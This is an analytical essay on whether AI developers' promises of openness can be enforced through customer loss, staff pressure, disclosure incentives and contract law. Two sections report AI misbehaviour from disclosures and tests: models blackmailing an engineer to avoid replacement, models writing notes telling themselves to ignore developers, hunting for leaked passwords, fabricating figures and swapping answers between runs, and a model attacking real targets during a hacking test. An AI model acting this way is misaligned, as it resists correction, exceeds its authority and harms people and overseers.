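Market position may matter more than it seems. Fable 5 was the most capable model available to the public, so researchers who lost its full help could not get anything as good from another company. A programmer whom OpenAI moved from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 got a model that was only slightly older. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing about a week before it released Fable 5, which gave reporters more reason to write about any trouble there and the company more reason to end it quickly. Three sets of cases are too few to show how much each of at least five important differences (severity, timing, audience, intent and market position) contributed.

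The choice of cases creates another problem. People compare Fable 5 with OpenAI's rerouting because Fable 5 caused a scandal, and a search that starts from a scandal will usually find a similar case that drew less criticism. Suppose two companies each have ten comparable lapses, and one of each company's ten causes an uproar by chance. Someone who compares the first company's uproar with a randomly chosen lapse by the second will find, nine times out of ten, that the second company drew a milder reaction, even though the public treats both companies the same way. Someone who started with the second company's uproar would reach the opposite conclusion just as often.

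Reputation may also have influenced the companies more than it influenced the public. Anthropic conceded within a day, as one would expect from a company with a valuable reputation for honesty, although the concession required fairly little of it. OpenAI had less to gain from changing its ChatGPT routing, because a notice that a conversation had become "sensitive" might upset the people the company wanted to protect.

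### Changing only the name

An experiment could isolate the effect of a developer's name. Participants would read the same account of a company that weakens its model's answers on some subject, but half would read that the company was Anthropic and half that it was OpenAI. Within each half, some would read that the company told users whenever this happened, and others that it hid the practice. Each person would see only one version, because anyone who saw two would guess the purpose and try to be fair.

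The version with a notice is important, because people may already like one company more than the other. Suppose, hypothetically, that readers rate how much a company is to blame on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Company tells users | Company hides it | Extra blame for hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| OpenAI | 40 | 60 | 20 |

Both companies receive 60 points of blame for hiding the limit, so a simple comparison would find no difference between them. But readers added 30 points for concealment by Anthropic and only 20 for concealment by OpenAI. The quantity of interest is the difference between those increases:

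(60 − 30) − (60 − 40) = 10.

A positive result would mean that Anthropic gets harsher reactions than other developers for similar concealment, as the expectation hypothesis predicts. A negative result would mean that its reputation makes those reactions milder.

This needs more people than simply comparing two groups, because the result combines four averages, each with some random error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 350 people in each of the four groups, or 1,400 in total.

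Even then, readers may react to a company's name for reasons other than its reputation for honesty. They may have opinions about Amodei or Altman, or use ChatGPT every day. The researchers could add two invented developers with identical descriptions, except that one has publicly promised to be honest with its users. If readers treated the real companies differently but the invented ones alike, the promise of honesty probably wouldn't explain the difference. The scenario should also describe something that no developer has done yet, so that readers don't just recall the Fable 5 dispute. Since it would attribute imaginary misconduct to real companies, the researchers should present it as hypothetical from the start.

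The same method would work for safety frameworks. Researchers could show policy specialists OpenAI's 2025 clause and Anthropic's 2024 footnote and ask how much each text weakens the policy. Half of the readers would see the correct company names, and the other half would see the names swapped. Specialists, programmers and the general public would need separate samples, because the fiercest critics of Fable 5 came from a small professional group whose views would barely show up in a national survey.

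An experiment on readers would still not explain why the press covers one incident heavily and ignores another. Researchers would have to collect real cases, using a rule set in advance. They could include, for example, every framework revision, undisclosed model change and reported security incident at five large developers over two years. Experts would rate the severity of each case from a description that left out the company's name, before anyone counted the news stories. The collection would include only cases that had become public, so a developer that reported its own failures more readily than the others would appear to have more of them.

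## How much does public anger cost a developer, and does it fall on those who disclose?

Public anger holds a developer to its word only if it costs the company more than breaking the promise saves. The best available figures show a small loss of customers, at least in the first few days. Developers that report their own problems also tend to face criticism sooner than those that stay silent, which may discourage the openness the public is asking for.

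### When lost trade is enough

Economists have studied when a company will keep a promise that no court can enforce. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) imagined a market where customers cannot check a product's quality before buying and can punish a firm only by refusing to buy again. Managers care only about money. If a firm cheats one customer, all the others learn of it and stop paying the firm's price for high quality.

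Even then, a firm may cheat. In a perfectly competitive market, the price just covers an honest firm's costs, so the firm loses nothing when customers leave. It will keep its word only if it charges enough above its costs that the future profits it would lose by cheating exceed the one-time gain. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" that customers pay for honest treatment.

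Real customers do not learn of every breach, so the condition also needs the chance of detection. A profit-seeking company keeps its promise if

gain from breaking it < chance of detection × loss of future trade.

This is the earlier inequality with customers as the enforcers. It has no separate term for whether anyone acts, because the loss counts only the customers who would leave.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has promised to always use the model its customers selected. It could save $30 million by secretly giving them a cheaper one at busy times. If they found out, some would leave for good, and the company would lose $20 million in profit every year. Discounted at 10% a year, that loss equals $20 million ÷ 0.10, or $200 million, today. The company therefore keeps its promise only if the chance of detection is above 30 ÷ 200, or 15%.

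| Invented case | Chance of detection | Loss if detected | Expected loss | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leave for good | 50% | $200 million | $100 million | Yes |
| The same, but the breach is hard to spot | 10% | $200 million | $20 million | No |
| Everyone finds out, but customers return after six months | 100% | $10 million | $10 million | No |
| Hard to spot, but the lost profit would have grown 5% a year | 10% | $400 million | $40 million | Yes |

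The last row reflects Klein and Leffler's point that a growing firm has more future trade to lose, so it needs a smaller premium to stay honest. With growth of 5%, the loss becomes 20 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05) = $400 million. The point applies well to AI companies, since one that makes no profit on its subscribers today may still have good reason to keep them.

But the mechanism fails if everyone knows when the firm will stop trading. The firm has no reason to be honest in the final period, so customers won't trust it then. That removes its reason to be honest in the period before, and so on back to the start. A start-up about to run out of money is close to this position. A developer may be too if its leaders believe that the next two years will decide which company dominates, since they will care less about customers they might lose in year five.

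Klein and Leffler also explain why a firm might spend heavily on its name. A company that buys something it cannot resell, such as an expensive sign with its logo, loses that investment if customers leave, so the investment works like collateral. A reputation for honesty works the same way, and the hypocrisy penalty increases what the firm stands to lose. If people would punish Anthropic more severely than a rival for the same deception, they have more reason to believe its promises. The collateral shrinks if people blame "AI companies" in general, because the firm that misbehaved then suffers only part of the damage.

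The theory concerns qualities that buyers discover by using the product, such as the taste of a hamburger. It fits some transparency commitments, since the programmer who noticed OpenAI's model becoming slower in February 2026 did so by using it. But a customer would notice nothing if a developer skipped testing whether its model helps with biological weapons, and any harm would probably fall on strangers. The chance of detecting that kind of broken promise depends mostly on the company's own reports, its staff and outside testers.

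### Customers who left

The best measurements of customers leaving an AI company come from a dispute about military contracts. On Friday 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost its contract with the Pentagon, which blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on military use. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, and social media users urged each other to drop ChatGPT. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Claude was the most downloaded app in the United States by Saturday.

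Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. These are for the United States:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls, Saturday against Friday | +295% |
| ChatGPT uninstalls, average for 28 February to 3 March against the previous 30 days | +200% |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT, Saturday against Friday | +775% |
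| ChatGPT downloads, Saturday against Friday | −13% |
| ChatGPT daily users, against a week earlier | −2% |
| Claude downloads, Saturday against Friday | +51% |
| Claude's subscription revenue through its app, Saturday against Friday | +25% |

The 2% figure is a better measure of the cost to OpenAI than the 295% figure that made the headlines. Very few people delete an app on an ordinary day, so deletions can quadruple without greatly reducing the number of users. If, hypothetically, 0.1% of users normally delete ChatGPT each day, an extra 0.8% would delete it over four days at three times that rate. People who delete the app may also keep their subscription or use the website. One-star reviews are even weaker evidence, since leaving one takes little effort.

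Daily users fell by 13% on Saturday, but some of that drop was probably due to the weekend, so the comparison with the previous week is more useful. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell by 17% on Sunday, but judging by the dates Lee gives, that figure compares a Sunday with a Monday.

Claude's daily users rose by 12%, 5% and 8% on three successive days, or about 27% in total, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger. Even if all of those new users had abandoned ChatGPT, OpenAI would have lost roughly 0.5% of its audience. The Pentagon dispute also can't explain all of Claude's popularity, because Claude had climbed from 124th place in Apple's US App Store in late January to somewhere in the twenties by 22 February, before the dispute came to a head.

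The anger still had an effect. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that Sam Altman admitted OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and planned to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. OpenAI, like Anthropic when it switched to a visible fallback in June, addressed a specific complaint with a fairly minor concession and kept what it mainly wanted.

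The episode provides less evidence about transparency, because most of these users were objecting to a military deal rather than a broken promise of openness. It shows that some people will switch chatbots within a day over a company's conduct, but they might not do so over a late system card. It also shows that a company can lose business by keeping its word. Anthropic held to its stated limits and won over consumers but lost a government customer, and Axios considered the long-term effect on its business unclear.

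The evidence for most other controversies is only anecdotal. People announced that they were cancelling Claude after the hidden limit on Fable 5 became known, and the sabotage allegations that November drew millions of views. But some of those viewers may not have been customers, and some of the people who said they were cancelling may have stayed.

Total revenue is a poor guide too, because these companies grow so quickly. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that its annualised revenue had risen from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. In those years OpenAI faced a boardroom crisis, the departure of leading safety researchers and the backlash over ChatGPT's hidden routing. Its growth shows that none of these was disastrous, but it could easily hide a real loss, because a company that triples its revenue every year makes up for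 losing 2% of its customers in about a week.

### Staff who can leave

Employees can impose two kinds of cost. They are hard to replace, and they know things that customers don't.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned the following May, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. Outsiders could not have measured how much it received. OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, within weeks.

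That same month Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements never to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embrassed, and within a week OpenAI told former staff that it would release them from the agreements. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking developers for a right to warn the public about risks. They explained that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

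OpenAI quickly conceded on the agreements. This concession was important because it made later breaches easier to detect. It also cost the company much less than restoring the promised computing power would have.

Staff don't always use their power to promote openness. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within five days. This was probably the strongest pressure that employees have ever put on an AI developer. Many of them doubted the accusation, which the board barely explained, and they stood to lose a great deal of money if the company collapsed.

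### Climate targets that disappeared

AI companies have not been making promises long enough for anyone to track many of those promises to their deadlines, but researchers have done this for climate targets. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, by Lu, Kim and Jiang, followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020. The final version appeared in *Nature Climate Change* in 2025.

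The researchers found that 633 companies reported meeting their targets and 88 reported missing them. The other 320, or 31%, had "disappeared", meaning that the researchers could find no outcome. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives Finnair as an example. In 2017 the airline promised to cut its emissions intensity by 17% by 2020. In 2020 its financial statements did not mention that target but included two new ones for later years.

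The missing companies probably did worse than those that reported an outcome, of which only 12% admitted failure. Of the 117 missing companies that had promised an absolute cut in emissions, an estimated 63% failed. If that rate held for all 320 missing companies, total failures would be about 290 rather than 88. This is a rough guess, because companies with other kinds of target may have done better.

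The study found news coverage of only three of the 88 companies that reported missing a target. Stock prices and trading volumes did not react significantly, and neither the companies' environmental ratings nor the tone of their press coverage suffered significantly. New targets, by contrast, received wide coverage when companies announced them, and rating agencies treated them as good news. A company could therefore get credit for setting a target and face almost no consequences for missing it.

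The study also provides slight evidence of a disclosure penalty. Of the 88 companies, 26 acknowledged in their sustainability reports that they had fallen short, and all three that received press coverage were among them. If journalists had picked three of the 88 at random, the chance that all three would come from this group was about 2%. Most likely, journalists learned of the failures from the companies' own reports. The coverage did no measurable harm, though three companies are too few to rule out a modest effect.

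Large AI developers face much closer scrutiny than the average company with a climate target. Reporters asked about Google's missing model card within days, and someone would almost certainly complain if an AI developer erased a well-known promise. The comparison with climate targets holds better for obscure promises with distant deadlines, such as OpenAI's pledge of computing power, which was meant to run for four years. AI developers could adopt the researchers' suggestion that companies announce in advance when they will report results, as they do with earnings, so that journalists and investors know when to look.

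### Do developers pay for owning up?

A disclosure penalty is harm a developer suffers because it reported a problem that others kept quiet about. Bad coverage after a disclosure doesn't prove there was a penalty, because the problem itself may deserve the criticism. There is a penalty only if a developer with the same problem would have done better by saying nothing.

Anthropic's report of blackmail comes closest to passing that test. In May 2025 the company described an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 worked at a fictional firm and read emails implying that an engineer there was about to replace it and was having an affair. In 84% of runs the model threatened to reveal the affair, even when the replacement would share its values. A month later Anthropic published similar tests on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail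 in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

The behaviour was common across the industry, but coverage continued to focus on Claude. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had traced the behaviour to internet text portraying AI as evil, and that its own later training "wasn't making it worse" but wasn't making it better either. *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* (Vermes, 2026) treated the original disclosure as a way of turning bad behaviour into hype, and the explanation as blaming the rest of humanity. Vermes has a fair point about responsibility, since Anthropic chooses what it trains on, but the article doesn't mention that rivals' models did the same thing. A reader could easily conclude that Claude was unusually dangerous, when the main difference was that Anthropic had published the test.

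If Vermes is right about the hype, though, the disclosure may have helped Anthropic, because customers can take a frightening report as a sign that a model is powerful. The net effect is hard to judge, and nobody has shown that Anthropic lost any sales because of the report.

OpenAI also reported unwanted behaviour by one of its own models in July 2026. The model was an internal one designed to work on its own for very long periods, and OpenAI's existing tests had not caught the behaviour. Mowshowitz responded in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that alarmism was not the solution but that "the correct amount of alarm is not zero".

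On 16 September OpenAI went further and published six reports on models still in training or testing. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a model that added instructions to its own working notes telling it to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such notes. Another model searched public code for leaked passwords to other companies' services and then invented earnings figures that it couldn't find. Others used an internal software store to swap answers between training runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

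The company also promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, usually ones that involve third parties, will take longer. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI meets these deadlines, because it decides which category a case belongs in and only its staff know when the countdown began. The deadlines also don't limit how long the company may take to notice a problem. Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025, while OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes behaviour "observed in the last six months". Both can be true if the company discovered some incidents long after they happened.

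The headlines were unflattering. Kobie (2026), written for IT professionals, was titled *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, and The Irish Times' headline, *'You do not answer to corporations or governments'* (2026), apparently came from one model's notes to itself. Other reactions were kinder. In ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), the analyst Lian Jye Su called the new process "internal and voluntary" but a step in the right direction.

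OpenAI might have faced trouble even if it had stayed silent. Its models had already broken into Hugging Face that summer, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* notes that the company promised a reporting framework only after new press reports about its agents misbehaving online. Official investigations have also followed some developers' disclosures, and these could harm developers more than any press coverage.

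### When a tester makes the disclosure

In the third case, the developer did not choose whether to disclose. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave several models a hacking exercise and found that some had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Its report, published on 4 August, counted 19 such actions in ten of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says the incident caused no real-world harm.

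On 23 October the AI Security Institute published a fuller account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and Anthropic released its own analysis the same day. Press coverage focused on the model. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) is typical of the tone. The institute had also made serious mistakes, since it had deliberately left internet access on, but a headline about that would attract fewer readers.

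Anthropic still deserved much of the attention. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports misconduct in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 79 runs for all the other models together. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation and found similar results in models from other developers, although the problems were "particularly prominent" in Mythos 5. Models often argued, for bad reasons, that their targets were simulated. They also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said an attack would hurt real people. Readers who saw only the headlines would not have learned that other companies' models behaved this way too.

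Anthropic acknowledged that the model's unsanctioned actions had "impacted real people and organizations", and pointed out that the test ran without the cyber safeguards the company uses on general-release models.

If there was a penalty here, it was for letting outsiders test a model. A developer that had refused access would have had no incident to explain. Four weeks after the August report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without the institute's tests. The White House's request to test new models first is a better explanation for this than retaliation, which nothing on the record supports.

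### Confessing, or staying quiet

Psychologists have studied whether it helps to reveal one's own failing before somebody else does, a tactic they call "stealing thunder". In 1993 Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle gave mock jurors a trial in which damaging information about one side came either from its opponents or from its own lawyer. Jurors were more lenient toward that side when its own lawyer revealed the information first. Arpan and Pompper later tested the idea on journalists, using an invented company in a crisis. The journalists found the company's spokesperson more credible when the company broke the news itself, but they were also more interested in the story. A developer that discloses its own failing may therefore get both fairer and more extensive coverage.

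These experiments compare confession with exposure. A company deciding whether to confess also has to consider that nobody may ever find out. Let *A* be the cost of admitting a problem, *H* the higher cost if someone else exposes it, and *d* the chance of exposure. Confession is cheaper only if

*A* < *d* × *H*.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that admitting a problem costs a company $30 million in lost business, while being exposed by others costs it $50 million. If exposure is certain, admitting the problem first saves $20 million. But if the chance of exposure is only 20%, silence has an expected cost of $10 million, so a company that considers only money will say nothing. It would admit the problem only if it thought the chance of exposure was above 60%.

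This may help explain why the break-in at Hugging Face became public quickly, since the victim could have announced it. It explains the September reports less well, because several of those incidents left few traces outside OpenAI. The company may have expected leaks, wanted to influence future rules, or thought disclosure was right.

Companies with climate goals often keep quiet about them, even when they have good news. South Pole, a climate consultancy, surveyed about 1,200 companies in 2022 and found that nearly a quarter planned not to publicise their climate targets beyond the minimum. DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025* similarly describes a majority of companies continuing their climate work quietly. Some fear being accused of exaggerating, and others want to avoid a political fight. Their silence shows that they expect disclosure to hurt them, but not that it does.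 Lu and colleagues found no measurable punishment even for companies that reported failure, so companies may overestimate the risk.

### Would equal duties remove the penalty?

If every developer had to report the same kinds of incident, a report would no longer single out the company that made it. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that there was "currently no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards", and OpenAI wants to develop common criteria with other developers and regulators. Common criteria would serve OpenAI's interests, since it now faces public anger for reporting incidents while its competitors can keep quiet, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

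A duty to disclose could add a fine for silence, but the fine would have to be large if exposure were unlikely. In the example above, with a 20% chance of exposure, it would have to exceed $100 million to make confession cheaper than silence. If the duty applied to every developer, it could also reduce the cost of confession, because readers would see comparable reports from all of them. If that cost fell from $30 million to $5 million, confession would be cheaper than the $10 million expected cost of silence even without a fine. Allison-Hope and Wallace want AI companies to borrow disclosure standards from financial reporting, which requires a company to disclose anything whose omission could reasonably be expected to influence its readers' decisions.

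But a duty to report what a company finds could discourage it from looking. Suppose one developer runs 1,000 tests and finds 20 incidents, while another runs 100 and finds five. The first has the safer record, at 2% against 5%, but it will look four times worse in a headline that counts incidents. Developers would need to report how much testing they did, and probably do a minimum amount. The law would also have to define an incident precisely enough that two companies with the same problem both reported it.

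Requiring all developers to disclose would not stop journalists from writing more about famous companies, and it would not make failure expensive. Stefan Reichelstein, an accounting researcher at Stanford, told Columbia News Service that companies' climate targets become much more credible where the companies must pay a significant price for their emissions.

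## Can a promise of openness be enforced as a contract?

Contract law can make breaking a promise expensive, because the person who received the promise can sue for what it was worth. But courts enforce only some promises. In most of the United States, a contract requires an offer, an acceptance, something of value from each side (consideration), and terms definite enough for a judge to tell whether someone has broken them.

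A company can make a contractual offer to the whole world. In the 1890s the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised in English newspapers that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed, and said it had put £1,000 in a bank to show it was serious. Louisa Carlill bought a smoke ball, used it, caught influenza and sued, and the Court of Appeal made the company pay. Few announcements by AI developers come close to this advertisement, which named a sum and asked readers to do something to earn it.

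Under promissory estoppel, a court may enforce a promise even if nobody gave anything in return for it. The person who made the promise should have expected someone to act on it, someone must reasonably have done so, and it must be unjust to leave them with the loss. California courts also require the promise to be clear. In 1982 two Minnesota newspapers promised a political consultant, Dan Cohen, that they would keep his name secret if he gave them documents about a candidate. They printed his name, he lost his job the same day, and after ten years of litigation the state's highest court upheld a $200,000 award under promissory estoppel. So courts can enforce a promise about information, at least when it was made to a particular person who suffered an obvious loss.

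### Pledges, safety frameworks and subscriptions

The White House pledges are very unlikely to be contracts. The government gave the companies nothing definite in return, and a judge could not easily decide whether a company had failed to "empower" a team. President Trump's description of the 2026 accord as "morally binding" also suggests that neither side expected it to be enforced in court. Even if the pledges were contracts, members of the public are not parties to them and could generally sue only if the parties meant to give them that right.

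A claim of promissory estoppel is slightly more likely to succeed, but only for someone who acted on the pledge. For example, a hospital might choose a developer because the developer promised to publish its safety tests, then have to replace the model when the tests never appeared. The hospital would still have to show that the promise was clear and that relying on it was reasonable, which is difficult when the pledge sets no deadline.

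Safety frameworks are more specific, but courts have been reluctant to treat a company's published policies as contracts. Some of the closest cases involve airlines that gave passenger records to government projects after the September 2001 attacks, despite the privacy policies on their websites. In 2004 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed a contract claim against Northwest Airlines, partly because general statements of policy are not usually contracts and partly because the passengers did not claim to have read Northwest's. A year later a judge in New York was more willing to treat JetBlue's policy as a contract, but dismissed the case because the passengers could not show they had lost any money.

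A customer suing over a safety framework would probably face both objections. Few customers read these documents, and if a developer skips a test for dangerous capabilities and nothing goes wrong, the customer has lost no money. Developers also reserve the right to revise their frameworks. This right would help Anthropic defend dropping its pause commitment more than it would help xAI, whose honesty threshold was still in force when xAI released the coding model that failed to meet it. Even against xAI, a customer would have to show that they bought the service because of the threshold and that the breach caused them a loss.

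Large customers can avoid most of these problems by copying the promise into their own contracts. A bank could require its supplier to publish a system card with every new model, and reserve the right to cancel and get its money back if the supplier does not. The promise is then definite, the bank has paid for it, and both sides know what happens if the supplier breaks it.

Individual subscribers also pay for what they get, so they clearly have a contract. The difficulty is how little the developer promises them in it. These are some of the consumer terms that two developers offered US customers:

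| | OpenAI, from December 2024 | Anthropic, in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the service | Provided "as is" | Provided "as is" |
| Changes to the service | Allowed, including for safety and ordinary development | Allowed, including removing features |
| Most a customer can recover | Payments over 12 months, or $100 if greater | Payments over six months, or $100 if greater |
| Where disputes go | Private arbitration, unless the customer opts out within 30 days | Courts in San Francisco |

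OpenAI's terms also barred customers from combining their claims. Business customers got somewhat more protection. OpenAI's November 2023 business terms guaranteed that its services would broadly match their documentation, including public documentation, so a business could argue that a false description in a public document breached its contract. Both companies generally limited what a business could recover to the fees it had paid over 12 months.

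### A subscriber who paid for weakened answers

Suppose a safety researcher paying $200 a month for Claude received deliberately weakened answers for two days in June 2026, when Anthropic secretly limited Fable 5's help with AI development.

The best contract argument would rest on the duty of good faith and fair dealing, which California law implies in every contract. A company with broad freedom to change its service may not use that freedom to deprive customers of what they paid for. The researcher could argue that Anthropic did this by secretly giving weaker answers, and that it had told customers in the launch announcement that they would know when a safeguard activated.

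Anthropic would have several good replies to a contract claim. The assurance in the announcement was about requests that an older model would answer. Anthropic had described the hidden limit in the system card, and its terms allowed it to change the service and promised no particular quality. No one who subscribed before the launch could have done so because of the announcement. Some of the customers most affected may have been building competing models, which the terms prohibited, so suing could have exposed their own breach.

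The researcher would also struggle to prove which answers were affected. A lawsuit might help, because US courts can order a company to hand over relevant internal records during discovery, and Anthropic's records might show when the limit applied. This makes litigation valuable even to someone who expects to win very little money, provided the case reaches discovery.

The researcher would win very little. Even if every answer had been worthless, the refund would be about $13, the cost of two days of a $200 monthly subscription. Ten thousand such subscribers would together recover about $130,000. If the weakened answers had ruined a $50,000 training run, the researcher would probably recover none of it, because the terms excluded indirect losses. Even if a court counted the loss as direct, the limit on claims would reduce the award to $1,200, or six months of payments.

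In California, a clause limiting a company's liability does not protect it from claims of fraud or deliberate injury. But in 2025 the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* that such a clause can limit damages for breach of contract alone. A customer who suspects deliberate deception therefore has good reason to sue for fraud rather than breach of contract.

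Anthropic has since made promises that would give future customers a better argument. It told users in an apology, reproduced in Willison (2026), that "you should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place", which sounds more like a principle than a promise. The company's later assurance about Opus 5.5's blocking safeguards would be more useful in court, although the terms of use could still limit any claim based on it.

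### OpenAI's founding promises in court

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, made the best-known attempt to enforce an AI developer's early promises. He first sued in a California state court in early 2024, claiming breach of contract and promissory estoppel. He alleged a "Founding Agreement" under which OpenAI would remain a non-profit and share its technology openly unless safety required otherwise.

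There was no signed document with that title. Musk pieced the agreement together from emails and from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which said the organisation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". OpenAI denied that the agreement existed. The certificate's wording would have been hard to enforce anyway, since a company can seek to do something and fail, and nobody had defined "when applicable".

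Musk withdrew that case in June 2024 and sued in federal court that August. The complaint centred on his donations to OpenAI, which totalled $38 million according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026), or about $44 million according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. By the trial in spring 2026, two claims remained. One was breach of charitable trust, alleging that OpenAI's leaders had misused money donated for a particular purpose. The other was unjust enrichment, alleging that they had made profits that it would be unfair to let them keep.

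A charitable trust, unlike a contract, does not require each side to give something, so it suited Musk's case better. His lawyer Steven Molo told jurors that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman "stole a charity". William Savitt, for OpenAI, replied that Musk "didn't get his way at OpenAI" and had sued only after founding a competitor, xAI. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

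On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form. Musk had three years to sue, and the jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, as WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports.

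Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the judge suggested that this would be difficult. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and when Musk learned of the plans is mostly a question of fact.

The verdict therefore doesn't establish whether OpenAI broke its founding promises or whether anyone could enforce them. It does show that legal deadlines work poorly for a promise that a company abandons gradually. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, took $1 billion from Microsoft the same year, and shared less and less of its research over the following years. A supporter who complained in 2019 would have been told that the mission was unchanged, but might have missed the deadline by waiting for clearer evidence. A specific promise with a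 date avoids this problem because it is clear when the company broke it.

### What OpenAI signed with California

OpenAI made much firmer promises in October 2025, when it needed permission to restructure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so they could have tried to block its plan to turn its business into a conventional for-profit company. OpenAI originally proposed ending its non-profit's oversight of that business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under the deal both states accepted, the non-profit kept control.

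In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI made a long list of commitments, and Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring. Each side therefore gave the other something valuable, which the White House pledges lacked. The commitments vary a lot in how easily anyone could show a breach:

| OpenAI's commitment | Could someone show a breach? |
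|---|---|
| Give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before the non-profit approves a change to the company's mission or control | Easily, by comparing two dates |
| Within a year, have a director besides the safety committee's chair who serves only on the non-profit's board | Easily, from the list of directors |
| Publish a report on progress towards the mission at least once a year | Easily if no report appears, but not if it is uninformative |
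| Consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security | With difficulty, since directors rarely write down a bad motive |
| Continue to reduce risks to teenagers and others | Hardly ever, since almost any measure would count |

The attorney general can take disputes to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his written consent. Senior staff must be available to meet his office every quarter. Bonta expressly relied on information OpenAI supplied and reserved all his rights, so he could reopen the matter over a serious falsehood. But the memorandum sets no fines and leaves a judge to decide the remedy for a breach.

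The arrangement also gives the public very little. Its terms apply only to OpenAI and the attorney general, so a customer or researcher would find it very hard to sue over them. OpenAI must publish its charter and annual progress reports, but it has to disclose planned changes of control only to the attorney general's office, and the regular meetings are private. OpenAI is therefore answerable to the attorney general, who may or may not share what he learns.

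Critics of the restructuring disagreed about how much the two states had achieved. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, counted 20 concessions. It called the result "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal, mainly because of the rule on safety decisions, but still considered it contrary to the charity's purpose. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* objects that the new controls are weaker than the old ones, under which decisions were, at least in theory, free from pressure to make a profit. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides who qualifies.

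A year later, critics judged in the *OpenAI Report Card* that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for non-profit control, "but not the intent". Two of the non-profit's 11 directors now serve only on its board. They are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whom OpenAI appointed on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. With his appointment, OpenAI did what it had promised, though the critics suspect a public relations move because it came amid an uproar over the attack on Hugging Face.

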